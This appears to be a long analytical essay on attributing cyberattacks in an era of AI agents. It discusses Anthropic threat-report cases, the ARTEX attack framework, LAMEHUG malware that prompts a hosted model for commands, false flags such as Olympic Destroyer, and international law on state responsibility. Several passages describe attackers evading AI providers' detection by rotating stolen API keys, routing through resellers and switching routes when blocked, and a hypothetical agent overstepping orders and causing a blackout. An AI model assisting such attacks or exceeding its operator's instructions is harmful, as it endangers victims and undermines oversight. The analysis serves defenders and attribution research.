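Seven of the 11 authors work at Alias Robotics, which makes the attack framework and one of the defenders, and another works at the company that supplied the networks. They declare no competing interests. Alias Robotics benefits from the finding that its product lets individuals operate like a state's hackers, so that finding deserves more scepticism than the finding that the personas behaved alike. The second finding does little to promote the product as a way to imitate particular groups.

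### Skill

CyberScoop explains that for decades, investigators treated a sophisticated operation as a sign of a state and a crude one as a sign of amateurs or petty criminals. Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 report that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation.

One of its best examples is GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. With Claude's help, the hacktivist developed an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and used it to create administrator accounts on at least four sites. They also took about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns, some of which included people's political opinions, and tampered with a victim's backups so that restoring them would cause reinfection. A few years ago, an analyst who saw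 a new exploit, custom tools and a list of political targets might well have suspected an intelligence service.

Guru and colleagues found that the median banned account had used AI for 16 techniques, a range they say might have suggested a well-resourced operation five years ago. GTG-1002, which Anthropic says was a Chinese state group, used 30, and several low-risk accounts used more. These numbers support Anthropic's claim but aren't independent confirmation, since all three researchers work there.

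They also report that technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of an account's risk score. That score measures how dangerous users were and does not identify them. Claude graded the users' skill from their prompts and use of tools, so the skill measure may be imprecise.

Anthropic's examples show that one person can now do work that used to take a team, but they don't show how often this happens. Some operations need things a model can't supply, such as substation equipment for testing an attack or the plans of a particular plant. Sophisticated code is therefore weaker evidence of state involvement than it used to be, but signs of expensive preparation are still fairly good evidence.

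A crude attack is also weaker evidence against state involvement than it used to be. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that Microsoft has seen prominent Chinese state-backed groups using ARTEX, a free hacking framework.

### Tempo

An attack's speed can show that the attacker used AI agents, but it does little to identify the attacker. Greig reports that Canadian officials had dealt with intrusions in which attackers gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing the target. In another case, according to Anthropic, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group used one stolen developer token to take full control of a victim's cloud environment in roughly three hours.

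Patience used to suggest espionage, because spies want to stay hidden. But attackers who use these frameworks trade stealth for speed, according to *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026). That includes any spies among them. In *Synthetic APTs*, the prompt for APT29 called for extreme stealth and operations lasting months or years. The agent still guessed passwords, and in one run the resulting alerts exposed it after about two hours.

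Working hours are also less informative, especially to a victim, whose logs may not separate the operator's instructions from the agent's own work. The victim would have to work out which events needed a person, such as choosing a new target, and even those could come from a list the operator had prepared days before.

### Language

A short label in the BlackEnergy operators' malware led ESET to guess that they knew Russian. Attackers can now ask a model to write labels, comments and phishing emails in any language without a foreign speaker's mistakes, as GTG-14010's operator did with recruitment messages in Arabic. Fluent Ukrainian in a phishing email is therefore poor evidence that a Ukrainian speaker sent it.

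Analysts could also mistake the origin of a tool for the origin of its user. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) identifies ARTEX's developer as a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. Attacker-controlled ARTEX systems also most often run Chinese models, mostly from DeepSeek. According to the FBI, DeepSeek's models are popular because they are capable and inexpensive, and because they help with anything described as security testing. Attackers in any country would benefit from these features, so a Chinese framework running a Chinese model is only weak evidence of a Chinese attacker.

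The language the operator writes instructions in would be better evidence. Those instructions are normally on the attacker's server, so investigators who gain access to it may learn more than from the victim's machines.

### ARTEX and the American notices

The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), published on 13 November, describes a tool that turns a goal stated in ordinary language into commands that AI agents carry out. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the user connects it to one such as Claude, GPT, DeepSeek or Kimi. The developer put it on GitHub in July, saying it was for authorised security testing, and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse. By then others had copied and modified it, and a paid version was also available. In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

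According to the FBI, "a variety of malicious cyber actors" had used ARTEX since at least August. In one set of attacks, on South Korean financial institutions, thieves took the personal information of about 67,000 people. In another, attackers used ConnectWise's cloud backup service to access more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. In both cases, ARTEX would be evidence that the attackers had a particular program, but the FBI does not suggest they were the same people.

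In its alert of 30 November, CISA covered five frameworks, including ARTEX, Cairn and PentAGI, and said it had responded to many incidents at federal, state and local bodies and critical infrastructure organisations. Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar warnings, according to *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026). Different attackers use Cairn. Amazon reported that Chinese hackers had used it against universities in Asia, and Google had seen it in intrusions at US aerospace companies.

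On 5 December, the FBI published *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which describes signs that defenders could look for. ("Super intelligence" is the term US agencies now use for AI.) The word "artex" may appear in file names or in the user agent, a label that a program sends to a website to identify itself. Other signs are bursts of automated scanning and new accounts with names created within seconds of each other. The notice also lists IP addresses, 102 by Constantin's count in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (2026).

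None of these notices names an attacker. The signs help find ARTEX, but any user who kept the defaults would leave the word "artex" behind, whether a criminal, a spy or an authorised tester. The FBI warns that attackers may alter their user agents and that cloud providers may reassign an address to a harmless customer.

The addresses could still help with attribution if analysts knew which ones the same attacker used. Four of them begin with 193.86.97, which might mean that one attacker rented them together or only that several attackers used the same provider. The FBI lists all 102 without saying which came from the same intrusion, so readers can't tell whether they belong to one group or dozens. Another security company can compare them with its own records, which outsiders couldn't do with GTG-1002.

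The FBI may have suspects it hasn't named. Like E-ISAC's report on the Ukrainian blackout, the notices are meant to help organisations defend themselves, and they describe tools with many users. A group could also make ARTEX distinctive again by modifying its private copy, as BlackEnergy 3 was more distinctive than the earlier criminal versions.

### What a shared tool does to the odds

The BlackEnergy calculation can be repeated for ARTEX. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst starts with odds of 1 to 3 (a 25 per cent probability) that Group X carried out an intrusion, and that Group X leaves traces of ARTEX in 40 per cent of its intrusions. How much finding ARTEX should change those odds depends on how often other plausible attackers use it.

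| Share of other attackers' intrusions with ARTEX | Likelihood ratio | Probability that Group X did it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 40 / 1 = 40 | 93% |
| 10% | 40 / 10 = 4 | 57% |
| 30% | 40 / 30 = 1.33 | 31% |
| 60% | 40 / 60 = 0.67 | 18% |

In the top row, finding ARTEX is strong evidence that Group X was responsible. In the third row it barely changes that probability, and in the last row it is evidence against Group X, because the other suspects use ARTEX more often. A popular free tool can move down this table in a few months, so an analyst would need a different ratio for an intrusion in November than for one in the week ARTEX came out.

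It would also be a mistake to count the tool's standard behaviour as extra evidence. Suppose the intruder scanned the network, tried common passwords and tested many cloud permissions in quick succession, and each of these actions seems twice as likely if Group X was responsible as if it was not. Multiplying the three ratios gives 8, which would raise the probability that Group X was responsible from 25 to about 73 per cent. But if ARTEX does all three whoever is using it, these actions add no evidence about who was responsible once the analyst has taken the tool into account.

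When skill no longer narrows the list of suspects, the starting odds for each one also fall. Suppose that only five groups were once capable of a certain attack and all were equally likely suspects, each starting at odds of 1 to 4. A rare clue with a likelihood ratio of 12 would raise the probability for one of them from 20 to 75 per cent. If AI makes 50 groups capable, again equally likely, each starts at 1 to 49, and the same clue raises the probability only from 2 to about 20 per cent. In practice, motive would still make some suspects much more likely than others, but analysts can rule out fewer of them as incapable.

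Evidence that doesn't come from the tool can still settle the question. Suppose the intruder in the third row of the table also used a server that is 20 times as likely to appear if Group X was responsible. The odds become 1/3 × 1.33 × 20, or about 9 to 1, which is a probability of 90 per cent. The server accounts for nearly all of the increase from the starting odds of 1/3.

### LAMEHUG and the prompts inside malware

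AI can also give investigators new clues, particularly if malware contacts a model while running. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described one such program, LAMEHUG. The attackers had posed as a ministry official and sent it to Ukrainian government bodies from a hijacked email account.

The LAMEHUG malware contained English instructions for Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It sent them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, and ran the Windows commands it got back. One prompt was for commands to collect details of the computer and its network, and another was for commands to copy documents from the user's folders.

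Anyone with a copy of the malware can read these prompts, which show what the attackers wanted even if the victim's logs are incomplete. The prompts are also easier to search for than the commands, because they stay the same while the model might word a command differently each time. If an unusual prompt turned up in two programs before anyone had published it, that would be good evidence of a common author.

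LAMEHUG also had to carry credentials for Hugging Face. Programs that share a credential probably have a common source, and Hugging Face may have records of when and from where someone used it. Most of those connections would come from victims' computers, where the malware runs. The most useful records might be from before the first attack, if the attackers tested the program on their own computer. Google later judged that the credentials were probably stolen, so the name on the account would do little to identify the attackers.

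CERT-UA linked LAMEHUG to APT28 with moderate confidence, but published much more about how the malware worked than about why it suspected that group. The prompts alone could hardly have identified APT28, since anyone could have written them and used the model. CERT-UA presumably relied on older kinds of evidence, such as the choice of targets, the delivery method and what it knew of the group's earlier campaigns.

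Analysts may soon have more prompts to compare. According to Balassone and colleagues, Google has identified at least five malware families, linked to APT28 and other attackers, that use language models to write or disguise code as needed. But once an analyst publishes a prompt, any other attacker can copy it word for word.

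## Planted evidence, stolen API keys and resold accounts

Attackers copied each other's traces long before AI models could help them. The best-documented case is Olympic Destroyer, malware that disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018. It knocked out Wi-Fi and the Games' website, so visitors could not print their tickets, and it stopped the lifts at a nearby ski resort. Britain and the United States later blamed Sandworm, which had made the malware look like the work of North Korea's Lazarus Group.

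### The forged header in Olympic Destroyer

Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research team, found two clues that pointed to Lazarus. Olympic Destroyer checked for a file named evtchk.txt, and Bluenoroff, an offshoot of Lazarus, had used a file named evtchk.bat in an attack on a bank in Bangladesh. Olympic Destroyer's wiper also erased only the beginning of large files, as a Bluenoroff wiper did. But the security company BAE Systems had already published descriptions of both features, so anyone could have copied them.

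A third clue seemed much stronger. Most Windows programs built with Microsoft's standard tools contain a "Rich header", a little-known record of which tools made the program and how many components each one produced, which can help identify where a program came from. The Russian security company Kaspersky found that the wiper's header exactly matched one from Bluenoroff and no other file the company knew of, according to *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* on its research blog, Securelist.

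Other evidence made Kaspersky's analysts suspicious. Kim Jong-un's sister was at the opening ceremony, which made it an odd target for North Korea. Lazarus protected parts of its malware with passwords of 30 or more characters and never stored them in the code, whereas Olympic Destroyer's code contained its password, "123".

The analysts then checked whether the header matched the program it was attached to. According to Securelist, the header described a program built with Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's programming software. But the wiper referred to a Windows component that didn't exist when that version came out, and its start-up code could only have come from Visual Studio 2010. When Kaspersky built a nearly identical program with the 2010 version, it got a completely different header, because somebody had copied the wiper's header from Bluenoroff.

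The attackers also seem to have forgotten the disguise once. On the day of the attack, someone in France uploaded another version of the wiper to a malware-scanning service. It had a genuine header and no longer waited 60 minutes before shutting computers down. Its timestamp was 10.42 a.m., over an hour and a half after the attack on the ski resort began, so Kaspersky thought the attackers had made this version in a hurry. Such timestamps are normally in GMT, although a programmer can change them. Kaspersky's explanation fits the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) of Sandworm's officers, which alleges that the attackers launched the wiper at one of the Games' IT suppliers at about 7.42 p.m. Korean time, or 10.42 a.m. GMT.

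### From the forgery to Sandworm

The forged header was good evidence that someone wanted to frame Lazarus, but it didn't show who. Other clues suggested Chinese groups. The Israeli company Intezer found that Olympic Destroyer shared 18.5 per cent of its code with a tool used by APT3, a Chinese group. That tool was based on Mimikatz, a free password stealer, which could have been the source of the shared code. Intezer also found a function that it had previously seen only in malware from another Chinese group, APT10. Recorded Future, a US threat intelligence firm, warned that overlaps with so many unrelated groups might be a sign of a false flag.

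Kaspersky noticed that the attackers had used the same VPN and web-hosting services as the GRU group APT28. Anyone could buy those services with bitcoin. Kaspersky considered that someone might be framing APT28 as well, and it did not name a culprit.

Later that month the Washington Post reported that anonymous US intelligence officials blamed the GRU and believed it had posed as North Korea, according to CyberScoop. The public could not check the officials' evidence. More evidence came from an analyst at the US company FireEye, whose work WIRED described in 2019. He followed a chain of connected internet addresses from the Olympic attackers to an operation against the 2016 US election, according to Slashdot's *How the 2018 Olympic Cyberattack Was Traced To Russian Hackers*.

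In October 2020 US prosecutors alleged that, in the months before the attack, officers of Unit 74455 had studied Lazarus malware so they could imitate it. The prosecutors also alleged that one officer had used some of the attack's infrastructure to create email accounts for phishing the Games' timekeepers. The UK government said on the day the charges became public that the unit had posed as both North Korean and Chinese hackers. The disguise was mostly in the malware, and the attackers' servers and phishing emails still linked them to their other operations.

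### Turla and the Iranian tools

Turla, a Russian group with suspected links to the FSB, used real Iranian tools instead of imitations. The NCSC's *Advisory* (2019) reported the findings of what Computer Weekly called a two-year investigation with the US National Security Agency (NSA).

In 2017 and early 2018, the NCSC warned about two programs, Neuron and Nautilus, that it had seen Turla use. Further investigation showed that the programs were very likely Iranian, and that the hackers behind them almost certainly did not know Turla was using them. Turla had broken into the Iranians' own systems and taken lists of victims, passwords, code and records of what the operators typed. It also used the control panel for another Iranian tool to install its own malware on the victims' computers.

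Neuron was a genuine program, so checking it for a forged header would not have helped. The investigators looked at which servers had connected to it. In some cases, the program had been installed from an address associated with Iranian hackers and later used from a server associated with Turla.

Turla also scanned more than 3,500 internet addresses for an Iranian backdoor. The hackers who installed it would presumably have known where it was, so the NCSC took the scanning as a sign that Turla had only partial knowledge of the Iranian operation.

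The NCSC said that Turla used the tools to gather intelligence, but did not claim that Turla wanted Iran to take the blame. Even so, a victim who found only Neuron could easily have blamed Iran for a Russian intrusion. Someone who had read only the NCSC's earlier warnings could have blamed Turla for an Iranian intrusion.

### What would it cost to fake?

After examining Olympic Destroyer, Cisco Talos argued that analysts should question any attribution based purely on software. The two cases suggest, more specifically, that analysts should give less weight to clues that are easy to fake and look for contradictions between independent kinds of evidence. A file name is trivial to copy, while copying a Rich header takes a sample of the right malware and some specialist knowledge. A history of connected servers is much harder to fake, especially if the imitated group's operations are already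 over.

Forgery limits how much even a very rare clue can prove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a header appears in half of a group's attacks and, by coincidence, in 0.1 per cent of everyone else's. The likelihood ratio is 500. If other attackers forge the header in 5 per cent of their attacks, the chance of finding it when the group is innocent rises to about 5.1 per cent, and the ratio falls to about 10. If the odds of the group's guilt were 1 to 4 before the header was found, the possibility of forgery lowers the probability of guilt after finding it from 99 to about 71 per cent. A rarer header would hardly help, because almost all the false matches would be forgeries.

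How hard it is to fake evidence also depends on the attacker. Most attackers would have found it very hard to get the keys needed to control Neuron, but Turla had already stolen them while spying on Iran.

Analysts can also be too quick to suspect a false flag. If they dismiss every clue that doesn't fit their theory as planted, no evidence can prove them wrong. Kaspersky avoided this problem by showing that the header contradicted the program.

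### Attacking with someone else's API key

An API key is a credential that lets a program use an AI model under the key owner's name and at the owner's expense. If an attacker uses a stolen key, the AI developer's records initially point to the owner. The account and its payment history are real, as the Iranian tools were in the Turla case, so the attacker doesn't have to forge anything.

Anthropic reports that GTG-50029, the French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys. The hacktivist collected keys that their owners had accidentally exposed and switched between them so that the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic. An analyst who looked only at the account names would have seen several unrelated customers, each running a small part of the campaign. The campaign targeted 42 organisations and got into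 at least 14 of them.

Anthropic doesn't say how it separated the hacktivist's requests from the key owners'. It published internet addresses the hacktivist had connected from, so the connections may have helped. The work would also have been a clue, because the hacktivist was building a search engine that exposed people connected with a political movement, and a customer who had merely left a key in public would have no reason to be working on the same project.

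GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group, had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial technology companies. In one case it stole about 26 gigabytes of data and hoped to get $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it. It then attacked a company in the AI industry and stole its API keys for several developers' models. The group immediately switched to those keys to continue attacking the same company and unrelated targets.

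The developer's records would have made it look as if the company was attacking itself. Companies often test their own security, so that isn't necessarily suspicious, but a normal test would not include strangers' networks. The group later attacked about 30 AI companies in four days to try to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed.

The stolen keys gave access to several developers' models. If the group had split its work among those models, each developer would have seen only part of it, under the same innocent company's name.

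### Many customers behind one account

With a stolen key, an analyst has to separate the attacker's activity from the legitimate owner's, but a resold account may have dozens of users and no legitimate owner. Anthropic says that resellers known as "transfer stations" use thousands of fraudulent accounts and stolen keys to pass on requests from people and companies that Anthropic doesn't serve. One pool of accounts that the Chinese company Alibaba used also carried requests from two of its competitors, DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

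Some users don't know which model they are using. Anthropic accuses Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, of secretly sending its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. One customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese army, uploaded surveillance data about one person, taken from cameras in Chengdu. An analyst who relied on the accounts' apparent locations would have looked in the wrong country.

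Anthropic says DeepSeek did much the same. One of the users whose requests DeepSeek forwarded was working with data from a Russian agency associated with the defence ministry, and the requests included valid passwords for a government database. The account belonged to a network serving a Chinese company, so if that user had been planning an attack, investigators who relied on the account could have blamed China.

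In both cases, Anthropic learned about the user from the content of the requests. It did not name either user, and access to a Russian database does not prove that someone works for the Russian government.

### Which checks still work?

The table shows how useful each kind of record is likely to be when an attacker uses a stolen key or a resold account. These are judgements based on the cases above, because nobody has published a test.

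| Evidence | Stolen API key | Resold account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name and payment details | Identify the key's owner | Identify the reseller or a victim of card theft |
| Internet address | Useful if analysts can separate the attacker from the owner | Usually the reseller's |
| Working hours | Mixed with the owner's | Mixed with other customers' |
| Content of the sessions | Useful | Useful once analysts have separated the customers |
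| Continuity of the campaign | Can connect several keys | Can connect several accounts |
| Victims' logs | Useful | Useful |

Continuity is valuable evidence because attackers who change keys usually want to carry on with the same work. For example, an affiliate of the ShinyHunters crime group used a stolen key for about three weeks while attacking new targets and continuing to develop a website for selling stolen card details. The website connects the sessions under the stolen key to the affiliate's earlier work. Continuity is weaker evidence if attackers share notes or tools.

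Victims' logs are useful because the attacker doesn't control both the developer's records and the victim's. If the model's tool calls match the commands that reached a victim's network, the attack in the session really happened. The API key's owner can also help by telling the developer which requests were its own.

Payments may still help if investigators can find the right ones. A thief using a stolen key pays the developer nothing, but a reseller's customer has to pay the reseller. Attackers who rented servers through resellers had to pay them too. Kaspersky traced a server used by the Olympic attackers to a reseller in Bulgaria, which provided the buyer's name, email address and last login. The name was probably false and the login led to a commercial VPN, so these details were not much use. US prosecutors later alleged that the GRU often rented servers from resellers and paid in cryptocurrency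 to hide its identity.

Identity checks have limits too. Anthropic can ask users to verify their identity if it suspects them of reselling access. But GTG-50020 got around similar checks at other companies by tricking people into verifying their identities and then taking over the verified sessions. Even a sound check identifies only the person who opened the account, who may not be the person using it.

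### Could a state stage the sessions?

There is no published case of a state using an AI developer's records to frame another country, so whether one could is a matter of argument. The main reason to think it would be difficult is that the records are long. Someone staging a three-month campaign has to keep the language, working hours, targets and stolen data consistent throughout, whereas a forger planting a header in a program only has to get a few bytes right.

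Suppose a forger makes a revealing mistake in 1 per cent of sessions. Over 200 sessions, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent, if the mistakes are independent. But AI could help the forger make fewer mistakes. A model could write every instruction in fluent Korean, and a program could send them only during office hours in Pyongyang. If this cut the rate of mistakes to 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one would fall to about 18 per cent. A long record is therefore strong evidence only if it contains things that would have been hard to fake. Repeating a claim to work for a ministry, for example, does not make the claim more reliable.

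Documents that only the framed group should have would be more convincing, but a state could steal them, as Turla stole the Iranians' code and passwords. It might also steal the group's API key and the notes its AI agents had saved, then use both to attack a third country. The developer would see an account that really belonged to the group, apparently continuing a real campaign. (AI imitations of known groups based only on public profiles have been much less convincing.)

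Such a forgery could still fail if the group was using its key from another place at the same time, or if the new targets made no sense for the group. The forger also wouldn't know exactly which details the developer records and compares, whereas the makers of Olympic Destroyer could examine a Lazarus sample for as long as they liked.

However, a fake that got past the developer would be harder for anyone else to expose. Kaspersky could test the forged header in Olympic Destroyer because it had a copy of the malware, but outsiders would have no session records to test, just as they have none for GTG-1002.

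## From a company's finding to a state's accusation

An AI company can close an account as soon as it suspects the user of spying, even if it doesn't know who employs them. A government that accuses another state has to connect the user to that state. If it wants to rely on international law, it also has to show that the state broke a rule.

UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, treats this legal question as one part of attribution, separate from the technical and political parts. A developer's session records can help a great deal with the technical part but are less useful for the legal part, which depends mostly on who works for whom and who gave the orders.

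### When the law holds a state responsible

The usual starting point is the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). Its articles are not a treaty, but governments and courts widely rely on them. Under Article 2, conduct is a wrongful act only if it is attributable to the state and breaches one of the state's international obligations. A government can therefore be certain who carried out an operation and still have no legal case.

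Under Article 4, a state is responsible for the acts of its organs, including its army and intelligence services. Article 7 extends this to organs that exceed their authority or disobey instructions while acting in an official capacity. Article 5 covers outside bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a company that runs a prison. For everyone else, the main rule is Article 8, which makes a state responsible if it instructed people to carry out the act, or directed or controlled them while they did it. A state can also take responsibility afterwards, under Article 11, by acknowledging the act and adopting it as its own.

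A state's control over a group is hard to prove. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, explain that the International Court of Justice required "effective control" in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, which concerned American support for rebels. It was not enough for a state to finance, organise and equip a group, select its targets and plan the operation as a whole. A direct instruction to carry out an attack would be enough even without effective control, because Article 8 treats instruction and control as alternatives.

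These tests matter most when a government wants to retaliate by doing something normally illegal. The articles allow such countermeasures only against a state that really is responsible, and only in proportion to the injury. Except in urgent cases, the injured state must first call on the other state to meet its obligations, give notice and offer to negotiate. Expelling diplomats and refusing visas are lawful, so a government can do either without meeting any of the tests.

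### What the UN's experts expect of an accuser

In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN agreed on 11 norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. UNIDIR (2026) describes them as voluntary and non-binding. The group also wrote that states should substantiate their accusations of wrongful acts. A later group, which included experts from the United States, Russia and China, added guidance in 2021. Just Security's *The Sixth United Nations GGE and International Law in Cyberspace* points out that this group reached consensus despite exceptionally high tensions between the main states.

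The 2021 United Nations report lists what a victim state should consider: the technical features of the incident, its scale and impact, the wider context, and the results of any consultations with the other states concerned. An AI company can supply much of the technical information, but it often can't see the damage, and it can't consult a foreign government on the victim's behalf.

The experts also encouraged states to substantiate their findings before reaching a conclusion. They said that an attack launched from a country's territory or infrastructure does not by itself make that country responsible. Consistent with this, Ukraine's energy ministry reported connections from a Russian internet provider in February 2016 without directly accusing the Russian government.

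A government can substantiate an accusation without publishing the evidence, for example by showing it to allies or to the accused state. Canada holds that states are not obliged to give the basis for an attribution, and Britain gave almost no basis for its accusations against the GRU between 2018 and 2020. Under the norms, outsiders therefore have a reason to ask for evidence but no right to see it.

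### A military unit, a contractor and two students

If the GRU's Unit 74455, a private contractor and a pair of students each broke into the same foreign ministry, the technical evidence might look much the same, but an accuser would have to prove very different things in each case.

For the GRU unit, the accuser only has to prove that the unit carried out the operation. Unit 74455 is part of the Russian armed forces, so Article 4 applies, and the accuser doesn't have to find out who in Moscow approved the operation. If the officers exceeded their orders, Russia would still be responsible under Article 7.

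Attributing a break-in to a state is harder when a contractor with a government client carried it out, because a contract doesn't turn a company into a state organ. Unless the law gives the company governmental authority, the accuser has to show that the state ordered this break-in or controlled how the company carried it out. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 95 per cent chance that the contractor did it. If it did, there is an 80 per cent chance that it was working for an intelligence service at the time, and if both are true, there is a 50 per cent chance that the service ordered this break-in. The chance that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.50, or 38 per cent, so an accusation that the service ordered the contractor to do it is more likely wrong than right, even though the contractor's involvement is almost certain.

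This complicates one of Anthropic's cases. The company had only low confidence that GTG-14010, which recruited Uyghur informants in Syria, was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than the agency itself. The difference may not matter much for a political accusation, but under the articles the accuser needs evidence of an order only if the group was a contractor.

The case for accusing a state is weakest for the students in GTG-10007. Some of their group's work matched Chinese intelligence priorities, which is evidence of a possible motive, but under the articles on state responsibility, a state is not responsible for an act merely because it benefited from it.

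A government with evidence against the students could still take the smaller step of sending China what it knows and asking it to investigate. Under another UN norm, states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts. The 2021 guidance specifies that notifying a state does not imply that the state is responsible. If China then did nothing, the government could complain about the inaction without having to prove that China had hired the students.

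In all three cases, the accuser also has to identify an obligation that the break-in breached. That is much easier for an attack that cuts off a country's electricity than for one that copies a ministry's email, because states routinely spy on each other and disagree about when international law forbids it.

### If an AI agent chose the steps

Nayak and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy doesn't change how Article 4 or Article 8 applies, because neither depends on whether a person or a machine performed the act. If a GRU unit gives AI agents a target and lets them act on their own, what the agents do is Russia's conduct. This seems right, since an army that fires a guided missile is responsible for the strike even if software chose the route.

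A state might instead argue that the agent's behaviour was unforeseen and beyond its control. Article 23 excuses a state in some such situations, but not if its own conduct caused the situation or it had accepted the risk. A state that released an agent into someone else's network would probably have done both.

Autonomous AI agents make it harder to tell what their operators ordered, because they make it more plausible that any damage was an accident. For example, a military unit might tell its agents to steal documents from an electricity company, and one agent might reset a controller to hide the intrusion, cutting power to a town. The state would be responsible for the agent's act, but the victim could not infer that anyone wanted a blackout. Intent matters because the UN norm on critical infrastructure refers to activity that "intentionally damages" it. It also matters to a prosecutor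 who wants to convict an officer, and to a government deciding whether the outage was a warning.

Developer telemetry can help here, because the prompts may show what the operator asked for. In the GTG-1002 campaign, the operators chose the targets and had to approve the move from scanning to breaking in, so each approval would be evidence that they intended the next step. If an operator instead writes one broad instruction and comes back a week later, the records may contain thousands of the agent's decisions and only one of the operator's. The agent's notes would show how the model interpreted the instruction, which may not be what the operator meant.

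When a contractor runs the agent, the accuser has to trace both the state's orders to the contractor and the contractor's orders to the agent. Article 8 depends on the state's orders, but the developer may have a record of only the contractor's.

Nayak and colleagues propose a treaty clause to clarify responsibility. A state that authorises an autonomous cyber system would be responsible for harm the system causes within the limits of that authorisation, even if no human chose the target. The state could escape responsibility by showing that it had kept enough human control, as measured by a score the researchers devised, and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits. This exception looks like a mistake. Under Article 7, a state answers for soldiers who disobey their orders, so the clause could give a state that uses AI a defence it would not have if it had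 used people. The clause also doesn't help identify which state deployed the system, as the researchers acknowledge.

### The distillation advisory

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of extracting the abilities of American AI models on an industrial scale. Several developers had already complained about the practice, and Anthropic published new figures two days later. The case is probably the fullest public example of a company's findings appearing alongside an official accusation.

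The accusation concerns distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The companies allegedly sent the American models huge numbers of requests, often through fraudulent accounts, and used the answers to improve their own products. They are accused of extracting outputs from models already open to customers, not of attacking a network. Two weeks earlier, FBI, NSA and CNMF's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) had covered hacking in the ordinary sense. Anthropic also calls distillation campaigns "attacks", which makes them easy to confuse with hacking.

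The table compares the allegations with the number of exchanges that Anthropic says each company had with Claude. The descriptions of the allegations come from SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Most of the counts are from Anthropic's September report, but the one for MiniMax is from its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February.

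| Company | What the agencies alleged | Anthropic's count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Extraction from Claude, GPT and Gemini since at least mid-2025, for its Kimi models | Over 23 million, May to July 2026 |
| Alibaba | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025, for its Qwen models | Over 151 million, May to July 2026 |
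| MiniMax | Extraction from Claude and Gemini, for its M2 model | Over 13 million, by February 2026 |
| StepFun | Extraction from Claude and GPT-5 models in late 2025 and early 2026 | None published |
| Z.AI, also called Zhipu | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July 2026 |

The agencies described groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, and up to millions of queries on a single topic. Requests went through resellers that removed identifying data, and if a provider blocked one route, the operators switched automatically to another. In some prompts, they asked a model to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. Such reasoning is valuable training material, and developers try to keep it hidden.

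All this is good evidence of a coordinated effort to collect training data, but weaker evidence of which company was behind each campaign. In its February post, Anthropic says it used IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms to identify the companies. The metadata led to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. Anthropic also compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with that company's published product plans. Outsiders can look up the profiles and plans, but not the metadata.

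According to SecureWorld, the agencies said that DeepSeek's campaign contributed to training its V3 and R1 models, and listed targets including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4. But DeepSeek had released the first versions of V3 and R1 by January 2025, before any of those three existed, so data from them could only have gone into later versions. The agencies also called DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. That figure was for the original V3, so the criticism depends on what DeepSeek collected before the end of 2024.

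### Are the two accounts independent?

The agencies and Anthropic agree on much, but they probably shared a lot of evidence. SecureWorld reports that the advisory described MiniMax redirecting its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours. Anthropic had published the same observation in February, along with the kind of prompt that the agencies later described. In April, the White House said it planned to share intelligence about these campaigns with AI companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A claim could therefore pass from a developer to the government and back, and seem better confirmed each time.

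The advisory's list of companies differs from the one in Anthropic's September report. It includes StepFun but leaves out Xiaomi and SenseTime. The agencies also described extraction from OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models, which Anthropic's records could not have shown in any detail. This suggests that the agencies had other sources, perhaps those developers. Pooling the records would be useful, because the agencies say the companies spread their requests across providers to avoid detection at any single point (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026).

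### Two counts of Alibaba's requests

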